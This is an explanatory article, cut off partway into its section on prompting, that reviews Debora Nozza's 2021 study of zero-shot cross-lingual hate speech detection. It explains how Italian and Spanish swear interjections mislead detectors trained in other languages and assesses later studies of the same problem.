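# Debora Nozza on the limits of zero-shot cross-lingual hate speech detection

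## Why train a hate speech detector in one language and use it in another?

A hate speech detector is a program that sorts posts into hateful and non-hateful, and a detector trained in one language can, in principle, sort posts in another. Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, tested this on English, Italian and Spanish posts and found that it worked much better for hatred of immigrants than for hatred of women. Her main explanation was that Italian and Spanish speakers use exclamations such as *porca puttana* (literally "pig slut") much as English speakers say "damn it", and detectors trained on other languages labelled those exclamations as misogyny.

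### Hate speech and offensive words

In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at a person for belonging to one. Groups are protected on grounds such as gender, race and religion, and the definition roughly follows American, British and EU law. It does not depend on whether the text contains swearing. Offensive language is a much wider category, which Jiang and Zubiaga (2024) describe in *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* as expressions that may upset or annoy others.

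A post can therefore contain swear words without being hateful, or be hateful without containing any. Both kinds appear in HatEval, a 2019 competition in which research teams built detectors for English and Spanish tweets about women and immigrants. Basile, Bosco and colleagues, who ran the competition, give examples in *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019). A tweet containing the words "Karma is a bitch" is labelled non-hateful, since "bitch" doesn't insult a woman there. Another tweet, which addresses the French president and calls the migrant crisis a plot by international powers against the identity of European peoples, is labelled hateful although it contains no swear words.

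A detector that learns from examples picks up whatever features of the text tend to accompany the label, such as swear words. Stappen, Brunn and Schuller (2020), in *Cross-lingual Zero- and Few-shot Hate Speech Detection utilising frozen Transformer Language Models*, ran into problems with this even when training and testing in English. Of the HatEval tweets that contained "bitch", 79% were hateful in the training and validation data, compared with 46% in the test data. A small neural network that they trained on this data wrongly labelled 1,564 of the 2,971 test tweets as hateful. Four fifths of those mislabelled tweets contained "bitch" or one of three phrases common in tweets against immigration. People used these words in different contexts in the training and test tweets.

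### The shortage of labelled posts

A detector for Italian usually works best when trained on Italian posts, provided enough of them are labelled, but many languages have few labelled posts. In May 2022, Röttger and colleagues counted the datasets in the largest public catalogue of such material and found 53 for English and 57 for 24 other languages combined. Those 24 languages averaged fewer than two and a half datasets each, and that average leaves out languages with none. The catalogue also covers abuse and offensive language in general, so a language may be listed without having any posts labelled for hate speech.

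Hateful posts are rare, which makes labelling slow. In one collection of almost 100,000 English tweets that Röttger and colleagues used, 4.97% were hateful. The organisers of HatEval searched for hateful tweets by monitoring the accounts of likely victims, downloading the histories of known haters and searching for keywords, but only about 10% of what they labelled was hate speech. They collected at least three judgements per tweet from crowd workers and added two from experts. Röttger and colleagues also count the harm to annotators from reading abuse among the drawbacks of labelling.

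According to Stappen and colleagues, Facebook blamed a lack of Burmese training data for the failure of its detection algorithms before the Rohingya crisis in Myanmar. If a detector trained on English labels worked in Burmese or Italian, platforms could avoid much of the expense of labelling and cover languages that have no labelled data.

### How a detector crosses from one language to another

Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer is meant to make this possible. Researchers train a detector on labelled posts in one or more source languages, then use it on a target language in which it has seen no labelled posts. The method relies on multilingual language models and has three steps.

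Developers first pretrain a neural network by hiding some of the words in ordinary text from many languages and training it to fill the gaps, which requires no labels. mBERT, the multilingual version of Google's language model BERT, was trained this way on Wikipedia in 104 languages. *Beto, Bentz, Becas* (Wu and Dredze, 2019) reports that the languages share a vocabulary of about 120,000 word pieces and that training used no dictionaries or paired translations. XLM-R, a later model from Facebook, was trained to do the same task on 2.5 terabytes of web text in 100 languages, according to *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). The open web is presumably a better source than Wikipedia for learning how people swear.

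The second step is fine-tuning. The developer adds a small classification layer to the pretrained network and trains both on labelled posts in a single language, such as English. Three or four passes through the data are usually enough. In the third step, the developer runs the model on Italian posts and uses the labels it predicts as they are.

The third step can work because the network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classification layer operates on those numbers instead of the words. If an Italian sentence receives nearly the same numbers as its English translation, the boundary the network learned between hateful and non-hateful English sentences will also be about right for Italian.

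mBERT does this in part. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences and computed the average shift from the English numbers to the German ones. They then applied that shift to each English sentence and looked for the nearest German sentence. In all but the lowest layers of the network, it was the correct translation more than half the time. They suspect that word pieces common to all languages, such as numbers and web addresses, act as anchors and draw the words around them into a shared space. This is only a hypothesis, and *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) still describes the mechanism as not fully understood.

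Early results were promising. Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT to identify nouns, verbs and other word classes in English, and it then tagged 91.6% of Italian words correctly, compared with 98.1% after training on Italian. After fine-tuning on Urdu, it tagged 91% of Hindi words correctly, although the two languages use different scripts. Conneau and colleagues trained XLM-R in English to determine whether one sentence follows from another, and it scored 89.1% in English and 85.1% in Spanish.

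Transfer between languages did not always work well. When mBERT was trained to label parts of speech in English and tested on Japanese, its accuracy fell to 49%. Wu and Dredze also tested it on sorting news stories by topic. It classified 68.9% of Italian stories correctly after training on English, compared with 88.0% after training on Italian.

None of these tasks depends much on what a particular community means by a curse. Hate speech detection does, and according to Nozza this is where transfer fails. Italians use *porca puttana* as an exclamation, but English speakers don't use the equivalent words that way, so English training posts cannot teach a detector that the phrase is harmless. Matching the Italian words closely to their English counterparts might even make things worse, because the detector would then apply the hateful associations of the English words to the Italian phrase.

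### The four settings that Nozza compares

Nozza varied the languages of the labelled training posts. With Italian as the target language, her four settings look like this:

| Setting | Labelled posts used in training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot cross-lingual | One or more source languages, nothing from the target | English and Spanish |
| Monolingual | The target language only | Italian |
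| Few-shot cross-lingual | Source languages plus a small sample from the target | English and Spanish, plus 1% of the Italian training posts |
| Augmented cross-lingual | Several languages, the target among them | English and Italian |

"Zero-shot" refers only to labels. mBERT was pretrained on plenty of Italian text, but in this setting it has no Italian posts labeled as hateful or not. The monolingual baseline uses the same pretrained model, so the gap between the monolingual and zero-shot scores is a fair measure of how much performance is lost without labels in the target language. The other two settings give an idea of how much of that loss a few labels, or many, can recover.

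### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose that 50 posts in 1,000 are hateful. Detector A labels every post non-hateful and is right about 950 of them. Detector B flags 80 posts, 40 of them correctly, so it makes 40 false positives and misses 10 hateful posts. Both detectors are 95% accurate, but A is useless because it finds no hateful posts.

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, which for B is 40 out of 80, or 0.5. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags: 40 out of 50, or 0.8. The F1 score combines them in such a way that it stays low if either is low:

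F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

B's F1 for the hateful class is 0.62. A flags nothing, so its F1 counts as 0. For the non-hateful class, both detectors score 0.97. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, which is 0.79 for B and 0.49 for A. *Investigating Multilingual Abusive Language Detection* (Steimel, Dakota and colleagues, 2019) provides a real example. In its English test set, a detector that calls every tweet non-abusive is right 68% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 0.41.

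Macro-F1 still depends on how common hate speech is in the test set. HatEval's organisers deliberately over-represented hateful tweets, which make up about 42% of their English test set. If detector B were given 1,000 posts with that share of hate speech and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would rise from 0.5 to 0.93. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate how well a detector will work on ordinary traffic.

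### What researchers believed before 2021

Only a few researchers had studied hate speech detection across languages when Nozza wrote her paper. She presents Stappen and colleagues as claiming that transfer is effective. They list the "efficiency" of zero-shot and few-shot learning among their contributions, but their results are more modest.

They worked with the English and Spanish tweets of HatEval and with XLM, a forerunner of XLM-R. They left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a classifier of about a million parameters on its output. Their best model had an F1 of 0.70 on Spanish tweets after training on Spanish, and 0.53 after training on English. They call the zero-shot results mixed. Based on the precision and recall they give for one baseline, their F1 appears to cover only the hateful class. If so, a detector that flagged every tweet in the Spanish test set would have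 scored about 0.58.

Two of their further experiments were more encouraging. When they machine-translated the Spanish test tweets into English, the English-trained model reached 0.64, and they inferred that the network's representations of the two languages were not perfectly aligned. Adding 1% of the training tweets in the target language raised F1 by almost 0.05, so few-shot transfer already looked more promising than zero-shot in 2020.

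Nozza objects that Stappen and colleagues scored tweets about women and tweets about immigrants together. The average can look acceptable even when the detector fails to detect hatred of one group.

Steimel and colleagues had been wary a year earlier, though about a different question. They trained separate detectors on English and German tweets, rather than moving a trained detector from one language to the other, and found that the design choices that suited one language mostly did not suit the other. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, was the best classifier for English, with a macro-F1 of 0.80, but it scored only 0.60 in German, where a support vector machine (an older and simpler kind of classifier) scored 0.72. Deleting untypical training examples improved results in English but worsened them in German. They concluded that one cannot optimise a detector for several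 languages at once, even with comparable data.

That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The English annotators had marked racism and sexism, while the German annotators had marked offensive language in general, and the English dataset was three times as large. The languages may differ in the way Steimel and colleagues suggest, but their experiment cannot separate differences between the languages from differences between the datasets.

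A fairer test needs posts in several languages labelled under one definition. Nozza took her data from three shared tasks that use the same definitions of hate speech against women and immigrants, so inconsistent labels are less likely to explain a failure of transfer between them. She had helped to organise two of the tasks, HatEval and the Italian misogyny competition AMI. Other researchers ran the third, HaSpeeDe, which supplied the Italian posts about immigrants. According to Nozza's *Curriculum vitae*, she was a research fellow at Bocconi University in Milan when the paper appeared, and her research centres on hate speech in many languages and on the fairness of language technology.

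## What did Nozza test, and what did she find?

Nozza used six sets of tweets, one about women and one about immigrants in each of English, Spanish and Italian. The English and Spanish tweets come from HatEval. The Italian tweets about women come from AMI, which Fersini, Nozza and Rosso (2018) describe in *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)*. The Italian tweets about immigrants come from the Twitter part of HaSpeeDe, which Bosco, Dell'Orletta and colleagues (2018) describe in *Overview of the EVALITA 2018 Hate Speech Detection Task*.

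| Target | Language | Source | Training tweets | Test tweets | Hateful share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | English | HatEval | 4,500 | 1,472 | 42% |
| Women | Spanish | HatEval | 2,882 | 799 | 42% |
| Women | Italian | AMI | 2,500 | 1,000 | 51% |
| Immigrants | English | HatEval | 4,500 | 1,499 | 42% |
| Immigrants | Spanish | HatEval | 1,618 | 800 | 41% |
| Immigrants | Italian | HaSpeeDe | 2,000 | 1,000 | 32% |

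She fine-tuned mBERT on each training set and on each pair of languages, then tested every detector on all three languages. In these main experiments she kept the two targets separate, because she thinks misogyny and racism need different approaches.

### Scores for women and for immigrants

These are the macro-F1 scores, with monolingual training in bold. The last row is for training on both of the other languages at once.

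| Training language | Women: Italian | Women: English | Women: Spanish | Immigrants: Italian | Immigrants: English | Immigrants: Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | **0.808** | 0.545 | 0.463 | **0.777** | 0.635 | 0.666 |
| English | 0.449 | **0.559** | 0.546 | 0.590 | **0.368** | 0.633 |
| Spanish | 0.337 | 0.558 | **0.839** | 0.683 | 0.596 | **0.630** |
| Both others | 0.440 | 0.502 | 0.603 | 0.706 | 0.538 | 0.657 |

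For hatred of women, transfer into Italian and Spanish fails badly. The Spanish-trained detector scored 0.337 on the Italian test set, below both random guessing (about 0.5) and flagging every tweet as misogynous (0.339). The score on English barely drops, but the monolingual score was already so poor that it had little room to fall.

Adding training tweets in a second language did little or no harm to detection in Italian and Spanish. When Nozza trained on English and Italian together, the Italian score was 0.798, and with Spanish and Italian it was 0.820. Spanish improved on its monolingual score, reaching 0.873 with English added and 0.878 with Italian. The detectors that failed on these two languages lacked labelled tweets in the target language. But adding Spanish tweets to the English training data cut the English score from 0.559 to 0.449, and adding Italian tweets cut it to 0.469.

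Transfer looks much better for hatred of immigrants. Detectors trained on English or Italian did at least as well on Spanish tweets as the one trained on Spanish. Nozza calls the zero-shot performance good, which seems too generous for the Italian results, where training on English instead of Italian lowered the score by 0.187 and training on Spanish lowered it by 0.094, both statistically significant drops. The Spanish result may also be partly due to a weak monolingual detector, which had only 1,618 training tweets, compared with 4,500 for English. Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022) object to these unequal sizes in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, and Spanish training did much better than the alternatives when they equalised the sets and reshuffled the tweets.

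The oddest result is the 0.368 scored by the detector trained and tested on English, about what it would get by calling every tweet non-hateful. Nozza traces this to hashtags such as #SendThemBack and #StopTheInvasion, which the HatEval organisers had used to collect tweets. The detector flagged a harmless tweet containing such hashtags even though it also contained words like "kids" and "school". Removing the hashtags from the training data raised the score only to 0.438, so they cannot be the whole problem. The mismatch that Stappen and colleagues found between the English training and test tweets also affects stock phrases such as "build the wall" or "illegal aliens". In the training and validation data, 92% of the tweets with such phrases were hateful, compared with 34% in the test data. A detector trained on Italian or Spanish tweets doesn't learn that association, which would explain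 why it did better on English than the one trained on English. That advantage is specific to this dataset and is poor evidence that transfer works.

Nozza also merged the two targets, as Stappen and colleagues had done. Zero-shot training on the two other languages gave 0.513 for Italian, 0.572 for English and 0.632 for Spanish. The Italian score falls between 0.706 for immigrants and 0.440 for women, so nobody could tell from it which target was failing. A careful reader would still have noticed a problem, because monolingual training on the merged Italian data scored 0.804.

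### A larger model

To check that the problem was not peculiar to mBERT, Nozza repeated the experiments on hatred of women with XLM-R.

| Training and test language | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Italian to Italian | 0.808 | 0.806 |
| English to Italian | 0.449 | 0.604 |
| Spanish to Italian | 0.337 | 0.511 |
| Spanish to Spanish | 0.839 | 0.859 |
| English to Spanish | 0.546 | 0.658 |
| Italian to Spanish | 0.463 | 0.404 |

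XLM-R does better in three of the four transfers, but still scores far below monolingual training. Transfer between Italian and Spanish is worse than transfer from English, which is surprising because Italian and Spanish are closely related. Nozza takes these results as further evidence that swearing causes the poor transfer. The results are compatible with that explanation, but she gives no count of XLM-R's errors on tweets with swear words, so the low scores could have another cause.

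### The swear words behind the errors

When Nozza read the tweets that the zero-shot detectors had misclassified, she kept finding taboo interjections. In Italian these were *porca puttana* and its near-synonym *porca troia*. The Spanish *puta* (literally "whore") can be an insult to women or just an intensifier, as in the exclamation *puta mierda* (literally "whore shit").

She then counted how many tweets containing these expressions each kind of detector labelled correctly:

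| Test language | Tweets with the expressions | Zero-shot correct | Monolingual correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 294 (29% of the test set) | 9 (3%) | 291 (99%) |
| Spanish | 627 (78% of the test set) | 365 (58%) | 514 (82%) |

Of the 294 Italian tweets, 276 contain *porca puttana*. The zero-shot detector labelled all of them misogynous, though annotators had judged them non-misogynous.

Spanish is less clear-cut because *puta* appears in both hateful and harmless tweets, so a detector cannot do well by treating the word as always hateful or always harmless. Basile and colleagues quote a HatEval tweet that complains about *una puta canción* ("a fucking song"). The word only intensifies the complaint, but the tweet is labelled hateful because it goes on to tell the singer Demi Lovato to sing and shut her mouth. The three best systems in the competition all missed it.

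### Which words tipped the decision

Nozza used Sampling and Occlusion, a method introduced by Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, to see how much each word contributed to a decision. Measuring a word's importance simply by blanking it out and seeing how the score changes gives a result that depends heavily on the neighbouring words. In a review that calls a film "not interesting", blanking out "interesting" makes the text less negative, so the word appears to be negative.

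Sampling and Occlusion reduces this problem by varying the neighbours. A language model generates plausible replacements for the words around the phrase. For each version of the text, the method computes the detector's score with the phrase present and with the phrase blanked out, and it averages the differences:

φ(p) = E[s(x) − s(x without p)]

Here p is the phrase, x is the text, and E is the average over the sampled neighbours. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) uses a hate speech version in which s is the detector's score for "hate" minus its score for "non-hate". A positive φ means the phrase pushes the decision towards "hate". The method scores phrases as well as single words, and a phrase's score need not equal the sum of its words' scores. This matters for *porca puttana*, because both words are insulting on their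 own but the combination usually isn't.

Nozza's main example is the tweet *ma poi come si fa a rompere la lavatrice porca puttana*, which she translates as "how the hell can you break the washing machine". The detector trained on English and Spanish labelled the tweet misogynous and treated the interjection *porca puttana* as a sign of misogyny. The detector trained on Italian treated the interjection as strong evidence that the tweet was harmless. A later model from *HATE-ITA* (Nozza, Bianchi and Attanasio, 2022) also classifies the tweet correctly.

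Nozza concludes that zero-shot detectors take the words literally. The scores show that the words affected the results, but not why. Another possibility is that *puttana* resembles *puta*, which appeared in hateful Spanish tweets in the training data. That might also help explain why detectors trained on Spanish did worse on Italian than those trained on English.

### Deleting the words, or adding a few labels

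Nozza tested whether the interjections cause the errors by training detectors on data without them, which should improve the scores if they do. The score rose from 0.449 to 0.662 for English to Italian, from 0.337 to 0.627 for Spanish to Italian, and from 0.545 to 0.660 for Italian to English. It barely changed for Italian to Spanish, from 0.463 to 0.479. She gives no figure for English to Spanish.

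The first of these gains is puzzling because English training tweets presumably contain no *porca puttana*, so deleting the phrase from them should change nothing. Nozza does not say why the gain occurred. She built on the code of Kennedy and colleagues, who deleted words from both training and test sentences in a similar experiment. If she did the same, the gain makes sense and would be good evidence for her explanation, because the same English-trained detector would be classifying the same Italian tweets with only the swearing removed. If she dropped whole tweets instead, the scores before and after come from different test sets and are hard to compare.

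She also tried few-shot transfer, adding a random 1% of the target language's training tweets (about 25 for Italian and 29 for Spanish). Over ten runs, models trained on English and Spanish plus the Italian sample averaged 0.660 on Italian, up from 0.440. Models trained on English and Italian plus the Spanish sample averaged 0.702 on Spanish, up from 0.603. If the phrases are as common in the Italian training data as in the test data, a sample of 25 tweets would contain about seven of them, possibly enough to teach a detector that they are harmless.

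The improvement doesn't quite prove, as Nozza says it does, that misogyny detection is entangled with these interjections. A detector could also learn from a few labeled Italian tweets what Italian misogyny looks like, or how often to flag a tweet. Adding 25 tweets without interjections would have been a useful comparison.

### How much of the failure do they explain?

Nozza's counts allow a rough estimate that she does not make herself. Imagine 1,000 Italian tweets, half of them hateful, and a detector with a macro-F1 of 0.808 whose errors are evenly split. It makes about 192 errors, 96 of each kind. The zero-shot detector got 282 fewer of the interjection tweets right than the monolingual one (291 minus 9), so add 282 false positives:

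- Hateful class: 404 found, 96 missed and 378 false positives, for an F1 of 0.630.
- Non-hateful class: 122 labelled correctly, for an F1 of 0.340.
- Macro-F1: 0.485.

The actual score for English and Spanish to Italian was 0.440. Fersini and colleagues report that the Italian test set has 512 misogynous tweets and 488 others, and with those numbers the estimate drops to 0.477. By this estimate, the interjections account for about nine tenths of the fall from 0.808 to 0.440. Nozza does not specify which detector the counts describe, so the estimate assumes it is the one trained on English and Spanish. It also assumes that all 282 extra errors are false positives.

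The deletion experiment suggests a smaller share, since removing the interjections recovered only about three fifths of the performance lost on Italian in transfer from English or Spanish. Some of the tweets may contain other things that a detector trained on another language would flag anyway. Even so, the interjections look like the largest single cause of the failure on Italian.

The same arithmetic gives a very different result for Spanish. The fall from 0.839 to 0.603 corresponds to roughly 190 extra errors in 799 tweets, of which 149 (514 minus 365) are on tweets with *puta*. That is about 78% of the extra errors, the same as the share of test tweets that contain *puta*, so the extra errors were about as common in tweets without the word as in tweets with it. This again assumes that the counts describe the detector trained on both other languages, but if they describe a lower-scoring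 one, the case for blaming *puta* is even weaker. Deletion also brought a negligible gain in transfer from Italian to Spanish, so there is little evidence that *puta* is why transfer into Spanish fails.

*Hijo de puta* ("son of a whore") might be an exception. It appears in 64 Spanish test tweets, 57 of them non-misogynous. The zero-shot detector classified 62% of the 64 correctly, and the monolingual detector 90%. But a detector that labeled all 64 non-misogynous would have been right on 89%, so the monolingual detector may be no better at distinguishing misogynous uses of the expression from other uses.

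### Weaknesses in the design

The same doubt applies to Italian. No misogynous tweet in the test set contains *porca puttana*, so a detector trained on similar data can learn to classify any tweet containing it as harmless, regardless of the other words. Its 291 correct answers out of 294 therefore don't show that it can distinguish an exclamation from an insult. Testing that would require misogynous tweets that contain the phrase.

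Other results also suggest that a detector can do well on the Italian data by using such shortcuts. A simple classifier that the AMI organisers trained on individual words was right on 83.0% of the Italian test tweets, almost as good as the winning system's 84.4%, but on only 60.5% of the English ones. Removing the interjections from the Italian training data also made the detector better at English, perhaps because without them it had to learn something about misogyny that also applies in English.

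The way the organisers collected the tweets also exaggerates the problem. They searched Twitter for words including *puttana* and *troia*, which brought in many exclamations. Tweets with *porca puttana* make up 57% of the non-misogynous Italian test tweets. The phrase must be far rarer in ordinary Italian conversation, so a zero-shot detector would probably produce a smaller share of false positives there, although it might well fail on the phrase every time it appeared. *Puta* was also among the most frequent search terms in the Spanish data.

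This weakens the comparison between women and immigrants too. Nozza describes the collection strategies as consistent across her datasets, but according to Bosco and colleagues, the Italian tweets about immigrants came from a search for neutral words and also cover Muslims and Roma. Tweets gathered with sexual insults will contain more misleading swearing than tweets gathered with neutral words, whatever the target. Some of the difference Nozza attributes to the target may therefore come from the search terms.

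Nozza limits her conclusions to the languages and datasets she studied, and she calls taboo interjections "one of the main hurdles" rather than the only one. She also believes that gender bias in the pretrained models plays a part. Her experiments cannot separate the effect of this bias from that of the swearing, since a model that already associates women with insults might be more likely to flag *porca puttana* until training on Italian labels corrects it.

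## Has the finding held up with other data and newer models?

Zero-shot transfer still fails in later tests, and more widely than Nozza reported. Montariol and colleagues cut each of her six datasets to 2,591 tweets, the size of the smallest, so that every detector had the same amount of training data. They also pooled and randomly re-split each dataset's training and test tweets, which removed the mismatch between the two that had distorted the results for English tweets about immigrants. They averaged every score over five runs.

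The table shows averages over the three languages for monolingual training and over the six language pairs for zero-shot transfer. Montariol and colleagues, like most later researchers, report macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The mBERT averages are calculated from their individual scores.

| Model | Women: monolingual | Women: transfer | Immigrants: monolingual | Immigrants: transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
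| mBERT | 80.1 | 46.7 | 76.6 | 58.0 |
| XLM-R | 81.1 | 54.9 | 79.1 | 61.6 |
| XLM-T | 83.1 | 61.3 | 79.8 | 62.8 |

The results differ most from Nozza's on tweets about immigrants. In her experiments, English training matched Spanish training on Spanish tweets about this topic, but with the equalised data mBERT scores 48.5 after English training and 80.9 after Spanish training.

Hate speech detection still transfers worse across languages for women than for immigrants. XLM-R loses 26.2 points for women and 17.5 for immigrants, so that part of Nozza's finding holds. But the tweets are the same ones she used, so the differences in search terms remain.

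### Further training on tweets and on other tasks

XLM-T, in the last row of the table, is XLM-R with further training on 200 million unlabelled tweets in more than 30 languages. The extra training narrowed the gap for women from 26.2 points to 21.8, but hardly changed it for immigrants (17.5 to 17.0). The English-to-Italian score for misogyny rose from 49.9 to 60.6.

That is roughly what one would expect if swearing were the problem, because a model pretrained on many Italian tweets has had more chance to learn that people use *porca puttana* in ordinary complaints, such as those about washing machines. The tweets could have helped in other ways too. But XLM-T still scored only 51.9 on Italian when it was trained on Spanish, compared with 90.3 when it was trained on Italian.

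Montariol and colleagues also trained XLM-R on other tasks in all three languages alongside hate speech detection in the source language. Labels for these tasks are plentiful, and the researchers hoped the training would teach the model something about the target language. Training on sentiment analysis and on finding the names of people and places raised the average transfer score for hate speech against immigrants by 2.5 points but lowered the score for hate speech against women by 4.7. Training on grammar lowered both scores.

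Sentiment training alone cut the Spanish-to-Italian score for misogyny by 9.6 points. Perhaps this is because people swear when they are annoyed, so sentiment labels may teach the model that *porca puttana* is negative but not that the phrase has nothing to do with women. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it seems less natural for transfer from Italian to English, which sentiment training also hurt.

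### Slurs and profanity

To find out which kinds of language are hard to classify, Montariol and colleagues ran their XLM-R detectors on HateCheck, a collection of short sentences written to test particular difficulties, such as slurs, threats, negation and counter-speech. For each kind of sentence, they report how the score changes when the training posts are in another language. Their caption doesn't make clear which score was subtracted from which, but they describe the negative figures for slurs as losses, so positive figures must be gains from transfer.

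| Kind of sentence | Women | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs | −17.22 | −14.72 |
| Profanity | +18.33 | −3.75 |

The gain on profanity seems to count against Nozza's explanation. If transferred detectors mistake swearing for misogyny, they should do worse than monolingual ones on sentences full of swear words, but they did much better when detecting hate speech against women.

However, HateCheck's profanity sentences include both hateful and harmless ones, and Montariol and colleagues do not score them separately. A detector that flags all swearing gets the hateful sentences right and the harmless ones wrong. It could still beat a detector that treats swearing as a sign of harmlessness, which one trained on the Italian tweets may well have learned to do. The figure is also an average over all six language pairs, so it could hide a loss on Italian. The result does count against the claim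 that transfer makes detectors worse at profanity in general, but testing the narrower claim about interjections would require separate scores for harmless Italian and Spanish sentences.

The loss on slurs suggests another way transfer can fail. An English-trained detector has seen no labelled examples of Italian slurs, so it may miss a post that any Italian would recognise as hateful. Nozza's explanation is about false positives, so it does not cover these missed posts.

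### The same problem within Spanish

Detectors trained on text from one country also lose accuracy on text from another country that shares its language. Castillo-López, Riabi and Seddah (2023), in *Analyzing Zero-Shot transfer Scenarios across Spanish variants for Hate Speech Detection*, trained detectors on tweets from Spain or from Latin America and tested them on both. They used BETO, a version of BERT pretrained only on Spanish, with equal amounts of training data for each variety.

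| Training tweets | Women: Spain | Women: Latin America | Immigrants: Spain | Immigrants: Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 89.6 | 70.5 | 69.6 | 64.9 |
| Latin America | 71.4 | 81.8 | 62.8 | 73.3 |

For misogyny, the detector trained on tweets from Spain scores 89.6 on tweets from Spain and 70.5 on Latin American tweets. Part of that drop occurs because the Latin American tweets are harder, since even the detector trained on them scores only 81.8. A fairer measure of the loss is the gap between the two detectors on the same tweets, which is 11.3 points on the Latin American tweets and 18.2 on those from Spain. For hate speech against immigrants, the corresponding losses are 8.4 and 6.8 points, so misogyny detection again transfers worse.

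Castillo-López and colleagues point to differences in usage as the cause. It cannot be a poor match between the model's representations of two languages, because everything here is in Spanish. For example, *tonta* ("idiot", said of a woman) is a much harsher insult in Spain than in Latin America. They applied SHAP, another method for estimating how much each word contributes to a decision, to one misogynous tweet containing the word. The detector trained on tweets from Spain put the probability of misogyny at 0.999, mostly because of *tonta*. The one trained on Latin American tweets put it at 0.018 and gave the word almost no weight.

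The detector misses an insult in *tonta*, while the error with *porca puttana* was flagging an insult that wasn't there. Both kinds of error were common across the test set. The detector trained on tweets from Spain made 117 false positives and 93 misses on Latin American tweets, and the one trained on Latin American tweets made 108 false positives and 131 misses on tweets from Spain.

One example is weak evidence for a cause, though, and the datasets differ in more than geography. More than half of the Latin American misogyny tweets available to Castillo-López and colleagues came from a Mexican collection with its own search terms and a single annotator, while the tweets from Spain came from a different collection. Those differences probably explain some of the loss. The researchers also found that the training tweets from Spain contained 50.3% of the nouns and adjectives in the test tweets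 from Spain, while the Latin American training tweets contained only 39.6%, but a change of topic would also lower the overlap.

### Fourteen languages and larger models

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber ran a much larger test in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, published in October 2026. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an openly available language model about fifteen times the size of XLM-R, separately on each of 14 languages and tested each detector on all 14. They repeated this with two smaller models from Google, Gemma-3-4B and the newer Gemma-4-4B. Most languages had between 7,000 and 9,000 training posts, about half of them hateful, but a few had far fewer.

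The 14 languages that Bokaei and colleagues studied include Spanish but not Italian. They also do not separate hatred of women from other hatred or count errors on interjections, so their study tests whether transfer fails in general, but not Nozza's explanation of why it fails.

Transfer from English to Spanish works much better here than in the earlier studies, but still not as well as training on Spanish. The last column of this table shows what the chat version of each model scored on Spanish with only an instruction and no task training.

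| Model | Trained on English | Trained on Spanish | Prompted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74 | 90 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 79 | 88 | 67 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 83 | 92 | 76 |

The gap is 16 points for LLaMA-3 and 9 for each Gemma model. The improvement over mBERT may not be due to the newer models alone, because the Spanish posts are also different and there are over five times as many training posts as Montariol and colleagues used.

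For some languages, training on another language's data worked as well as training on their own. LLaMA-3 scored 80 on Persian after training on Persian, 80 after training on Arabic and 79 after training on Indonesian. Neither Arabic nor Indonesian scored higher than Persian, although Bokaei and colleagues say that both "outperform" it. The comparison also favours Arabic, which had 4,500 hateful training posts, while Persian had only about 1,000.

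Urdu and Bengali are a better comparison because they had equal amounts of data. Training on Urdu matched training on Bengali with LLaMA-3 (79 each) and beat it with Gemma-3 (76 to 70).

Combining related languages helped even more. When Bokaei and colleagues trained LLaMA-3 on English, French and German together, it scored 94 on Spanish, above the 90 it reached with Spanish training alone. This zero-shot result is the strongest against the view that a detector always needs labels in the target language. The combined training set was nearly three times the size of the Spanish one, which must account for some of the gain. The jump is still surprising, because the model scored only 74 when trained on English alone and 68 on German alone, and the experiment is worth repeating on data from other sources.

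Bokaei and colleagues then looked for what predicts good transfer. Across the 182 pairs of different languages, the score correlated most strongly with linguistic similarity (0.46), which they measured from a database of grammatical and other features. It correlated less strongly with overlap in the years when the posts were written (0.35, for pairs with known dates) and with the difference in the number of hateful training posts (−0.19). These factors are hard to separate. English, French, German and Spanish are similar languages, and the same research team also assembled all four datasets, with posts from the same years.

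A correlation of 0.46 allows many exceptions, and detecting misogyny in Italian is one of them. All three models that Montariol and colleagues tried did this better when trained on English than on Spanish, which matches Nozza's results. This fits the suspicion that *puta* in Spanish training tweets misleads a detector about *puttana* in Italian.

Bokaei and colleagues also read some of the posts that detectors had classified correctly or incorrectly. Detection of explicit hate transferred well even between distant languages. A detector trained on Persian caught a French post telling a "filthy race" to die, and one trained on Spanish caught crude insults against feminists in Chinese. But the Spanish-trained detector missed a Chinese post that disparaged women by alluding to an emperor whose reputation was ruined by the Yang family. A detector trained on Korean did much better on such posts.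 Bokaei and colleagues hypothesize that shared culture may explain this.

Good transfer on explicit hate is compatible with Nozza's account. A detector that reacts to any crude wording would catch the French and Chinese insults, but it would also flag a harmless Italian post swearing at an appliance. Checking for this fault requires harmless posts with crude wording, and nearly all the examples that Bokaei and colleagues discuss are hateful.

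### Prompting a large language model

A developer can also skip training and ask a large language model whether a post is hateful. This approach, called zero-shot prompting, avoids one source of the problem because the model isn't trained on English labels that could mislead it about Italian.

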